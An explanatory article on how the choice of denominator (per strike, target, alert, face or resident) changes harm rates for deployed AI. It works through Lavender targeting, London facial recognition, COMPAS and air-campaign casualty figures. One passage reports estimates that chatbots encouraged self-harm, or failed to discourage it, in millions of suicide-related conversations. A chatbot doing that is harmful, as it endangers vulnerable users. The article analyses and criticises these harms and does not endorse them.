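# Choosing the denominator when measuring harm caused by deployed AI systems

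## How a harm rate is built

A harm rate is the number of harms per unit of something, such as deaths per million miles, injuries per thousand operations, or wrongful arrests per hundred searches. Traffic engineers and epidemiologists have long used such rates to compare dangers. Regulators, companies and researchers now apply them to deployed AI systems, including software that proposes military targets, self-driving cars, and chatbots. The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. For example, targeting software may appear safer than the method it replaced when its harms are divided by the number of attacks, but more dangerous when they are divided by the number of residents.

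### The terms

A harm rate divides a count of harms, such as civilians killed or people injured (the numerator), by a quantity such as strikes, miles or users (the denominator). CDC's *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a training text from the US public health agency, describes counting the cases, dividing by an appropriate denominator, and then comparing the result over time or between groups. Before cases can be counted, someone has to decide what a case is.

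A useful denominator measures exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure has no natural unit, so whoever calculates the rate has to choose one. *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (Nilsson, 2004), a Swedish thesis on road safety, lists eight units in common use, including inhabitants, registered vehicles, kilometres, hours on the road and trips.

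The harm rate is harms divided by exposure. The same harms can look very different depending on how exposure is measured, as American road deaths in 2024 show. *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (Zipper, 2026) gives almost 12 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, more than twice the figure for Australia or Israel. The US road safety regulator's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (NHTSA, 2026) gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles.

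Total harm is the number of people harmed in a stated place and period, with no denominator. Evans (2002), in *Transportation Safety*, treats deaths per year as a rate, but totals are worth keeping separate because a total grows when people use a system more, while a rate may not.

The baseline is the harm expected without the AI system, or with the people or tools it replaced. Epidemiologists usually get theirs from a comparison group, which the glossary of CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice* describes as the source of the background or expected level of disease. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether three deaths per thousand operations is a good result or a bad one.

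### The identity

One equation ties these terms together:

total harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

The number of people hurt equals exposure multiplied by risk, where risk is the number hurt divided by exposure. Exposure cancels, so the equation holds for any unit of exposure. Nilsson draws it as a rectangle whose width is exposure, height is risk, and area is the number of people hurt. Changing the unit changes the rectangle's shape but not its area. The choice of denominator therefore changes only how that number splits into an amount of use and a risk per unit of use.

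The right-hand side can have more than two terms. Under Nilsson's rule, the numerator of each ratio becomes the denominator of the next, and the last numerator is the harm being measured. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* applies this rule to pedestrians. It multiplies the distance or time they are exposed to traffic by the collisions per unit of exposure and the deaths per collision. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, which gives European guidance on evaluating automated driving, likewise splits deaths and injuries into exposure, risk and consequence.

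For a military attack the chain is:

civilian deaths = targets × strikes per target × civilian deaths per strike

A target is a person, building or object that a military has chosen to attack. A strike is one attack, which may release several munitions and hit more than one target. The middle term is included because one target may be struck several times, and because targets and munitions are often reported separately, as in the comparison of bombing campaigns by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

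### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. An air force operates over an area with one million residents. Its staff pick targets by an old process in one period and by an AI-assisted process in a later period of the same length.

| | Old process | AI-assisted process |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strikes | 200 | 4,000 |
| Strikes per target | 2 | 4 |
| Civilian deaths | 50 | 300 |
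| Deaths per target | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 5 | 30 |

Multiplying targets, strikes per target and deaths per strike gives the correct totals of 50 civilian deaths (100 × 2 × 0.25) and 300 (1,000 × 4 × 0.075). Deaths per target fall by 40 per cent and deaths per strike by 70 per cent, but six times as many civilians die.

People with different questions need different figures, so none of these is wrong. A commander deciding whether to approve one more target needs deaths per target, which measures how reliable a single use of the process is. A resident wants to know the chance of being killed, which has risen from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 3,300. A court asking how much harm the air force did needs the total, 300 deaths. The resident's risk and the total change in proportion here only because the population is fixed. In a population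 of ten million, the same 300 deaths would be 3 per 100,000.

The gap between the 40 per cent and the 70 per cent comes entirely from the extra strikes on each target. Each extra strike adds to the denominator of deaths per strike, so an air force could lower that rate by bombing rubble, without making any civilian safer.

In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Slovic notes that between 1950 and 1970 accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. He suggests that a government that needs a certain amount of coal would look at deaths per ton and a labour leader would look at deaths per employee. He goes on to argue that "real risk" does not exist apart from such choices. The coal figures support a narrower claim, that some denominators fit a given question and others do not. If a labour leader asks about the danger to miners and the mine owner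 answers with deaths per ton, the number is correct but doesn't answer the question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats exposure in deployed AI as part of what an evaluator sets out to measure, not as a correction to apply afterwards.

Travel is a clearer case of a ranking that changes with the denominator. In European figures from 1999 that Nilsson reproduces, flying killed 0.08 people per 100 million person-kilometres and driving killed 0.8, so flying was ten times safer by distance. Per 100 million hours, flying killed 36.5 people and driving killed 30, so driving was slightly safer by time. Kilometres are the sensible unit for someone who has to get from Stockholm to Rome, because the distance is fixed. Hours make sense for someone comparing an hour in the air with an hour doing something else.

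Whether the AI-assisted process in this invented example reduced or increased harm also depends on the baseline. Suppose the air force would have attacked all 1,000 targets anyway. At the old rate of 0.50 deaths per target, 500 civilians would have died, so the new process prevented 200 of those deaths. Now suppose the staff could never have found more than 100 targets without the software. The baseline is then 50 deaths, and the new process added 250. Choosing a different denominator can't establish what the air force would have done otherwise. Mengesha and colleagues call for the same comparison in AI monitoring generally, saying that a full analysis has to consider net harm, meaning AI-related harm minus the harm that AI avoids by displacing other causes.

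### When total harm rises

If use grows by a factor of *g* and the harm rate changes by a factor of *f*, total harm changes by a factor of *g* × *f*. Total harm rises when *g* × *f* is greater than 1, meaning that use grows by a larger factor than the harm rate falls.

In the invented example, targets grew by a factor of 10 and deaths per target changed by a factor of 0.6, so total deaths grew by a factor of 6. Strikes grew by a factor of 20 and deaths per strike changed by a factor of 0.3, which gives the same result because both calculations count the same deaths. To hold deaths at 50, the new process would have needed to cut deaths per target by 90 per cent, to 0.05, instead of by 40 per cent. Equivalently, it would have needed to cut deaths per strike to 0.0125.

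The National Research Council's *Key Transportation Indicators* (2002) describes a public dispute of this kind. Some people pointed to rising deaths in crashes involving trucks, others to a falling rate of deaths per truck mile. Both indicators were correct, since truck travel had grown by more than the risk per mile had fallen.

US road deaths barely changed between 2019 and 2025. NHTSA counted 36,355 deaths in 2019, or 1.11 per 100 million miles, and projects 36,640 for 2025, or 1.10. The rate fell by about 1 per cent, but people drove more, so deaths rose by 285. Revising the 2025 projection down by 1 per cent would erase that increase.

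The gap is much wider in an estimate that Mengesha and colleagues made for chatbots. They estimate that US users sought support over suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The rate fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent, while the total grew by roughly two thirds. These numbers are rough because the team extrapolated OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other company's chatbot. The team's own simulation gave only 59 per cent weight to the finding that exposure rose while the rate fell.

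A total count of harms doesn't show whether a system is more dangerous or just more widely used, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure separately. The total is still needed, because a rate alone doesn't show how much harm occurs. The National Research Council's summary compares a road with 10 crashes in 12,000 miles of travel and a road with 100 crashes in 120,000 miles. The rates are identical, but work on the busier road would help more people.

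The identity gives no reason to expect that doubling use will double harm, because the rate may change as use grows. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a statistical study of crashes on stretches of road, found that crash counts grow as traffic raised to a power between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the type of road. With those exponents, a road with twice the traffic has about 1.4 to 1.6 times the crashes. Its crashes per mile driven are therefore 19 to 30 per cent lower, though no car or driver is any safer. An AI system's harm rate might also fall as use grows, or it might rise as people give the system harder tasks. Determining which happens requires data on that system.

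### Three ways a rate can move on its own

A falling rate is evidence of a safer system only if certain other factors have stayed the same. Most problems come from changes in who counts as harmed, how completely investigators find the harms, and what counts as exposure.

Definitions of harm change surprisingly often. Texas recorded 414,614 traffic crashes in 1994 and 298,143 in 1996, a fall of 28 per cent, but in between the state had stopped counting crashes in which nobody was hurt and no vehicle needed towing. Even counting deaths requires a rule, and NHTSA counts a road death only if the person dies within 30 days of the crash. Definitions of harm are looser still for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI systems, finds that AI usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, which points to a falling rate. However, its incident index combines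 harms that happened, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, and the paper calls the index very noisy. In the invented campaign, an air force that reclassified 100 of the 300 dead as fighters would cut deaths per target from 0.30 to 0.20 without changing any of its attacks.

Undercounting deaths lowers the measured rate, but it doesn't change the percentage fall between two processes if the same share of deaths is missed under both. If investigators find 60 per cent of the deaths each time, they record 30 and then 180. Recorded deaths per target go from 0.30 to 0.18, which is still a 40 per cent fall. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they put more trust in trends than in levels. But suppose the same few investigators now have twenty times as many strikes to look into, and the share of deaths they find drops from 60 per cent to 20. They record 30 deaths and then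 60, so deaths per target appear to fall from 0.30 to 0.06. That is an 80 per cent fall, twice the true improvement.

Exposure is the easiest of the three to adjust, since the operator of a system usually holds the only complete record of its use. If each of the 4,000 invented strikes released two bombs, an air force that switched to counting bombs would halve its rate, from 0.075 per strike to 0.0375 per bomb. A company with a chatbot could lower its rate even more. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a company divided its chatbot's bad replies to such users by everyone who opened the app that week, instead of by the users at risk, its rate would be more than 600 times smaller.

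## Errors per person flagged: what an accuracy figure leaves out

The operator of software that picks individuals out of a crowd can divide its mistakes by the number of people it flagged or by the number it checked. The second rate is nearly always far smaller, so it is tempting to use, as it is for a chatbot with many users. Two systems have enough published numbers to calculate both rates. They are Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and the live facial recognition used by London's Metropolitan Police.

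### Lavender's 10 per cent

The Lavender figures come from an investigation that two linked Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published in April 2024 after interviewing six intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an entry in a public archive of reported AI harms, reproduces it. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the traits of known members and looked for them in everybody else. About 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior, scored above a threshold and became potential targets. Around two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining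 the evidence for each name.

The remaining 10 per cent is a false discovery proportion, the share of flagged people whom the system flagged wrongly. If it holds for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A false positive rate instead divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of people the system should not flag. In Gaza that is nearly all of the 2.3 million residents, so dividing by the whole population gives almost the same rate.

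| Denominator for the same 3,700 people | Rate |
|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | 10% |
| 575,000 adult men (if a quarter of residents are adult men) | 0.6% |
| 2.3 million residents | 0.16% |

An officer about to approve a strike needs to know the chance that the person on the screen was marked by mistake, which is 1 in 10. An official could truthfully say that Lavender left more than 99.8 per cent of Gaza's civilians unmarked, but that figure is useless to the officer. The middle row is the relevant one for a man living in Gaza, because the officers said they rejected marks on women as probable mistakes.

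The Israeli military disputes most of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and said that analysts must verify each target independently. If targets were verified that way, fewer than 10 per cent of the people struck were mistakes. But the officers described spending about 20 seconds per name confirming that the target was male, a check that can't catch a man who was wrongly marked.

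The IDF's flat denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 and Local Call obtained. In it, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranked them against a threshold. He also said that humans make the final decision. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

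### How firm the 3,700 is

Even if the officers' account is right, 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either side of 10 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The threshold is a bigger problem. A senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold the army set. On days when targets ran short, the army attacked at a lower threshold. The software's classifications are less certain for people just below the old threshold, so mistakes should be more common among them. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the sample came from a list of 25,000 people with 10 per cent wrong, and that a lower threshold then added 12,000 people with 30 per cent wrong. The list would hold 6,100 mistakes, an error rate of over 16 per cent,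 but the quoted rate would still be 10 per cent.

The accuracy figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. The investigation describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it. B. said the definition of an operative was at times broad enough that the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Checkers who count police officers as correct would report a higher accuracy figure for the same list than checkers who don't.

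Some mistakes happen after a person is marked. A militant gives his phone to a son or brother, and the army follows the phone and bombs the wrong man at home with his family. B. said most of the mistakes were of this kind. Checking whether a name on the list belongs to a militant would not detect these mistakes.

Multiplying 10 per cent by 37,000 gives 3,700, the number of people whom the system wrongly put at risk. It does not establish how many of them, if any, were killed, because the army did not strike everyone it marked. B. spoke of killing "thousands", and another officer said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Nobody has published the number of marked people who were struck.

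### The people standing next to the target

The accuracy check measured only whether each marked person belonged to Hamas, so it did not count a neighbour killed in the strike as an error. If the system marked 100 people and all were militants, its accuracy would be perfect even if an air force killed a thousand civilians while bombing them.

That is a serious gap in this case. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The table shows the effect of different numbers of bystanders killed per strike, assuming that 100 marked people are killed in separate strikes and 10 of them were marked by mistake.

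| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed | All people killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| 5 | 510 | 600 | 85% |
| 15 | 1,510 | 1,600 | 94% |
| 20 | 2,010 | 2,100 | 96% |

Accuracy is 90 per cent in every row, but with one bystander killed per strike, civilians are already the majority of the dead. Correcting the 10 wrong labels, so that all 100 marked men are militants, would save 10 civilians in any row, while one fewer bystander death per strike would save 100.

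Accuracy still matters more than that comparison suggests, because a strike on the wrong man kills his household too. With five bystanders per strike, the 10 mistaken strikes kill 60 civilians, all of whom would have lived if the army had not attacked those 10 men. Counting each misidentification as one error understates the deaths it causes by a factor of six.

The rows for 15 and 20 are ceilings, and they can't describe the average strike on the list. Fifteen bystanders for each of 37,000 people would be 555,000 deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. The Gaza Health Ministry counted about 15,000 people killed in the first six weeks. If the army struck 3,000 marked people in that time, the average could not have been above four bystanders, even if every death the ministry counted came from one of those strikes. (The ministry may have missed some deaths, which would raise that limit.)

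B. said that the ceiling also changed, from almost no limit in the first week to 15, then five, then a higher number again. The officers said that the software for estimating how many people were in a house was inaccurate, so the ceiling didn't reliably limit deaths in any single strike. If the officers are right, the ceiling does show how many civilian deaths the commanders were prepared to accept. The IDF denies that it approved strikes by category and says that it weighs expected civilian harm for each one. Counts of civilians killed per target and per strike are a better guide to what happened than the ceiling or the accuracy figure.

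### Better than an analyst?

The officers who defended Lavender reasonably argued that people make mistakes too, and that an exhausted or grieving analyst may make more of them. B., who like his colleagues had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If analysts working through the same names would have been right 80 per cent of the time, they would have wrongly marked 7,400 people, twice as many as Lavender did.

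That argument needs a measured error rate for analysts on the same task and some reason to think they would have marked as many people. The public record on Lavender contains neither. The officers' own account suggests that analysts would have marked fewer. Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and B. said the military built the system so that it could attack them automatically. Analysts who were right only 80 per cent of the time but marked 1,000 people would have made 200 mistakes, against 3,700 for the more accurate machine.

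The United States has at least compared people with software. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in military imagery. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported lower Pentagon figures. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in poor conditions such as snow, while analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. These figures are out of date, because AI that reads images has improved a great deal since then.

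Accuracy figures for tank-recognition software have a different denominator from Lavender's. A test of how often software identifies the tanks in a set of pictures divides by the number of tanks, so if the software scores 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent are mostly tanks that it overlooked or took for something else. Lavender's 90 per cent divides by the number of people it marked, which leaves out the militants it missed. Software that overlooks 40 per cent of tanks might still be right nearly every time it reports one, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

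Speed also changes the comparison with human analysts. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the software platform that grew out of the programme helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. Striking ten times as many targets means more mistaken strikes unless the error rate falls by at least 90 per cent.

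### Faces and alerts

The same dispute arises over police facial recognition, where the data are much better. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each one with a watchlist, which in London has around 18,000 people on it. When a face scores above a set threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police's log of every live facial recognition deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), runs to 16 October. Its entries add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 alerts that the force confirmed as false. The log's "false alert rate" column divides false alerts by faces, which gives a rate over that period of 0.0004 per cent, or about one false alert for every 270,000 faces. Dividing by alerts instead gives 0.6 per cent, or one in 169.

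The choice of denominator makes the most difference when a large share of the alerts are false. In Cricklewood on 3 August, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The log records a false alert rate of 0.028 per cent of faces scanned, but a sixth of the alerts were wrong. In Uxbridge on 1 October, there was one false alert in 12,308 faces, and the log records a rate of 0.00008 per cent. The correct figure is 0.008 per cent. Someone seems to have put a percentage sign after a plain fraction, making the rate a hundred times too small. Hardly anyone has a feel for numbers that small, which may be why the error went unnoticed.

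Both rates are legitimate. A shopper wondering whether to avoid the high street cares about the chance that the cameras will wrongly pick them out, which is tiny. That is the chance each time they walk past a camera, so someone who passes twice a day faces it twice. A person whom an officer has just stopped, or a magistrate deciding how much weight to give an alert, needs the rate per alert. That rate is also low, at 0.6 per cent. Even if all of the roughly 50 further alerts logged as true but unconfirmed were false, it would be about 2.3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent reported for Lavender.

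The force's publicity nevertheless counts errors per face scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people who walked past fixed cameras in Croydon. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026), repeats the figure. The 173 arrests allow a rough estimate of the share of alerts that were false. If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most one alert in 174 was false, close to the 0.6 per cent for the whole city.

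The two measures gave very different results in a British Transport Police trial of facial recognition at London railway stations. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, reported in June that the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned, slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's, but 100 per cent of alerts. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that the trial ended after the cameras had scanned more than half a million faces, with still only one false alert and no arrests. One alert is too little evidence to conclude that all future alerts would be wrong, but the trial shows that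 a system can have a tiny error rate per face without correctly identifying anyone.

The two rates diverge because the rate per alert depends on how many wanted people walk past. In the Metropolitan Police figures, about one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert. If the same cameras scanned as many faces and made the same 17 false alerts in a place where only one passer-by in a million was on the watchlist, they would produce about five correct alerts, and nearly 80 per cent of all alerts would be false.

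Critics also object to what the police count as an error. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, leading to 962 arrests. A true alert means that the software matched a face to the right person on the watchlist, not that the police wanted to arrest that person. Responding to these results, Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that the police did not want to arrest most of the people flagged. The number of arrests, 46 per cent of the number of alerts, is consistent with this. Some people are on the watchlist because a court has restricted what they may do, and the force counts checking on them as a success. Big Brother Watch also regards the scan itself as a harm to everybody who passes. On that view, the number of people harmed is in the millions, and improving the software would not reduce it.

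### When two groups have different base rates

Eight of the ten people behind London's false alerts that year were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the comparison. If half the people who could have set off a false alert were Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. If a quarter were, it would do so about 0.04 per cent of the time. A half might be reasonable if the denominator is alerts, and a quarter if it is passers-by, depending on who is on the watchlist and who uses the streets where the police park their vans.

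The base rate, meaning the share of a group who really should be flagged, limits how far error rates can be made equal between groups. In an invented example, the software finds 80 per cent of the people it should flag in each of two groups of 1,000, and 20 per cent of its flags in each group are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who should be flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
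| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False discovery proportion | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, even though nobody has treated the groups differently. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so group B, which has fewer correct flags, also has fewer mistaken ones. Those mistakes are also spread over more innocent people.

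The argument over COMPAS, software that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was about which denominator to use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those whom the police did not rearrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Both sides calculated correctly from the same records, but Northpointe, the company behind the software, used the defendants rated higher risk as its denominator. The police rearrested 63 per cent of the Black defendants in that group and 59 per cent of the white ones, so the rating meant much the same for both.

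The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), set out the equation that binds them:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [d ÷ (1 − d)] × s

Here *p* is the base rate, *d* is the false discovery proportion and *s* is the share of people who should be flagged that the system does flag. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *d* and *s*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone who should be flagged. In the ProPublica data, about 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were rearrested, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016, with exceptions when the groups have equal base rates or when prediction is perfect.

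The theorem doesn't determine which rate should be equal, and it takes the base rates as given. In the COMPAS data, the base rates are rates of rearrest. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap in *p* comes from policing, and a score that predicts rearrest equally well for both groups will reflect that difference. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care most about the false positive rate, since detention on a wrong score harms that defendant just as much whatever share of other people's scores was right.

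## Civilian harm per target, per strike and per munition

Counting wrongly flagged people leaves out the bystanders who die beside them, so analysts of air campaigns divide civilian deaths by the number of targets attacked, strikes carried out or munitions used. Militaries publish all three figures.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the opening days of the American and Israeli war on Iran with earlier campaigns. It distinguishes between targets hit, strikes and munitions dropped. Militaries have no common standard for which number to publish, and there is no typical ratio for converting one into another. An air force that reports hitting 2,000 targets may have dropped 2,000 bombs or 20,000.

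### One air campaign, four denominators

Israel's part in the 2026 war shows how much the measures can differ, because the Israeli military published a count for each denominator. i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* gives about 4,000 targets, 10,800 "strike points" and 18,000 bombs, from more than 1,000 strike missions. No separate count exists of the civilians killed by Israeli bombs, so the table uses an invented figure of 500 deaths.

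| Denominator | Count | Deaths per unit, if 500 civilians died |
|---|---|---|
| Strike missions | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Targets | 4,000 | 0.125 |
| Strike points | 10,800 | 0.046 |
| Bombs | 18,000 | 0.028 |

The rate per bomb is one eighteenth of the rate per mission, for the same 500 people.

"Strike" is the least reliable of these units. IDF's *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), the Israeli military's own summary of the war, counts 10,800 strike points as "strikes". But The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported an Israeli count, up to 31 March, of more than 800 airstrikes using about 16,000 munitions, or about 20 per strike. On 5 March, the same military had already declared 2,500 strikes, according to Airwars. A running total can't fall, so "strike" must have meant a hit on one point in the 5 March count and something like a whole mission in the later one. Using the wrong meaning would put a figure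 for harm per strike out by a factor of about ten.

Target counts are only slightly more consistent. In the first 100 hours, Israel announced that it had hit 750 targets in Tehran, yet its summary of the whole war lists just over 670 "high-value sites" there, alongside 2,700 "components". For Israel's 12-day war on Iran in June 2025, Airwars uses the official figure of 900 targets, while Iran International's *Israel struck over 1,480 targets in Iran during 12-day war* (2025) gives a figure more than 60 per cent higher, from Israeli media and defence sources.

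Reporters also confuse targets with strikes. The headline of IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026) gives the Pentagon's count of 13,000 targets as strikes. If American forces struck each target as often as Israeli forces did, 13,000 targets would mean about 35,000 strikes, and the true rate of harm per strike would be little more than a third of the rate calculated from the headline. Even Airwars, which explains the difference carefully, puts the 2025 American campaign in Yemen at more than 1,000 targets in its March analysis and more than 1,000 strikes on a page from August.

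### Deaths per target in five campaigns

The American and Israeli militaries have published target counts most consistently, so these counts allow the widest comparison. The table divides civilian deaths by the number of targets. Airwars supplies both numbers for the first four campaigns but does not divide them, and it warns that the number of munitions is a poor guide to civilian harm.

| Campaign | Targets | Civilians killed, at least | Civilians killed per target |
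|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 (Israel) | 11,000 in 23 days | 6,000 in the first month | 0.55 |
| Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation (Israel) | 1,600 | 271 | 0.17 |
| Yemen, 52 days in 2025 (US) | 1,000 | 258 | 0.26 |
| Iran, 12 days in June 2025 (Israel) | 900 | 200 | 0.22 |
| Iran, 28 February to 8 April 2026 (US and Israel) | 17,000 | 1,701 | 0.10 |

Published target counts for the Iran 2026 row differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), says the number of targets reached 13,000 "by the one-month mark". The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, gives a lower figure for that date, more than 11,000 on 28 March, and reaches 13,000 only in its 6 April edition. CENTCOM's figures cover American targets alone. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from CSIS,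 likewise treats the Israeli targets in the opening phase as additional to the American ones.

The deaths, by contrast, were caused by both air forces. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop*, a joint brief by Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that American and Israeli airstrikes had killed at least 1,443 civilians by 23 March. Dividing 1,443 by 13,000 gives 0.11 deaths per target, but the death count ends two weeks before the target count, and the target count omits Israel's 4,000. HRA, which has a network of sources inside Iran, later counted at least 1,701 civilians killed in the war up to 8 April, a figure published by its news agency, HRANA, in *Between Missiles and Repression*. Dividing that by the two air forces' combined total of about 17,000 targets gives the rate of 0.10 in the table. The simpler calculation comes close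 only because its two errors happen to nearly cancel.

The Gaza row also has mismatched periods, because it divides 6,000 deaths over a month by 23 days of targets. If Israel kept hitting targets at the same pace for the rest of the month, the rate would be about 0.4. Airwars' August page, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), lists at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen, not 258, which lowers the Yemen rate to 0.22. Using 1,480 targets for June 2025 lowers the rate for that month from 0.22 to 0.14.

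Every death count in the table is a minimum, and the 2026 count may be further below the true number than the others. HRA includes a death only when two independent sources corroborate it, and Iran's government had cut internet connections to about 1 per cent of normal. HRA also recorded 714 dead whose status it could not confirm. If all of them were civilians, the 2026 rate would be 0.14, the same as the June 2025 rate calculated with the higher count of targets. Reaching even the Yemen rate of 0.26 would take about 4,400 civilian deaths, more than the 3,636 deaths of all kinds that HRA documented.

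The 2026 war probably had the lowest rate per target of the five, though the difference from June 2025 is uncertain. Only Gaza had more civilian deaths in total. The two air forces killed more than eight times as many civilians in Iran in 2026 as Israel had in June 2025, because they hit about 19 times as many targets and killed a little under half as many civilians per target. HRA recorded at least 252 civilian deaths on 9 March alone, about as many as Airwars counted in the whole 52-day campaign in Yemen.

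A low rate per target may also reflect what the air forces chose to bomb. CENTCOM lists air defences, missile sites, ships and submarines among its targets, while many of the targets in Gaza were homes, where civilians are more likely to be present. Airwars says that population density, the rules soldiers must follow and the quality of intelligence also affect civilian harm. None of the published totals separates these influences from the effect of AI.

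Deaths per resident give a different order again. The 6,000 deaths in Gaza were about 260 per 100,000 residents. The 1,701 deaths in Iran, which has around 90 million people, were about two per 100,000. A person in Gaza faced more than a hundred times the risk of a person in Iran, although the rates per target differ only by a factor of four to six.

### How often a strike kills anyone

Many published claims about precision are based on counts of strikes instead of deaths. In 2017 the records of the US-led coalition against Islamic State implied that about one in every 157 of its airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017) and concluded that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate implied by the coalition's records.

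The official figure is that one in 157 strikes killed at least one civilian, though people sometimes misquote it as one civilian death per 157 strikes. The difference can be large. In March 2017 an American strike in Mosul brought down a building where civilians were sheltering, and the United States eventually accepted that it had killed 105 civilians. That strike counts as 105 in a tally of deaths but as one in a tally of harmful strikes.

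The coalition counted harmful strikes that its own reviewers had accepted, and Khan and Gopal counted those they found on the ground. The denominators also differ. The coalition divided by all its strikes in Iraq, while Khan and Gopal worked in towns and districts that Islamic State had held, where a bomb was more likely to land near a family. Some of the factor of 31 therefore comes from deaths that the coalition missed, and some may come from where Khan and Gopal looked. The gap is smaller for the whole war in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, the coalition has accepted killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300, about six times as many. The coalition accepted more deaths after 2017, so the two comparisons don't cover the same admissions.

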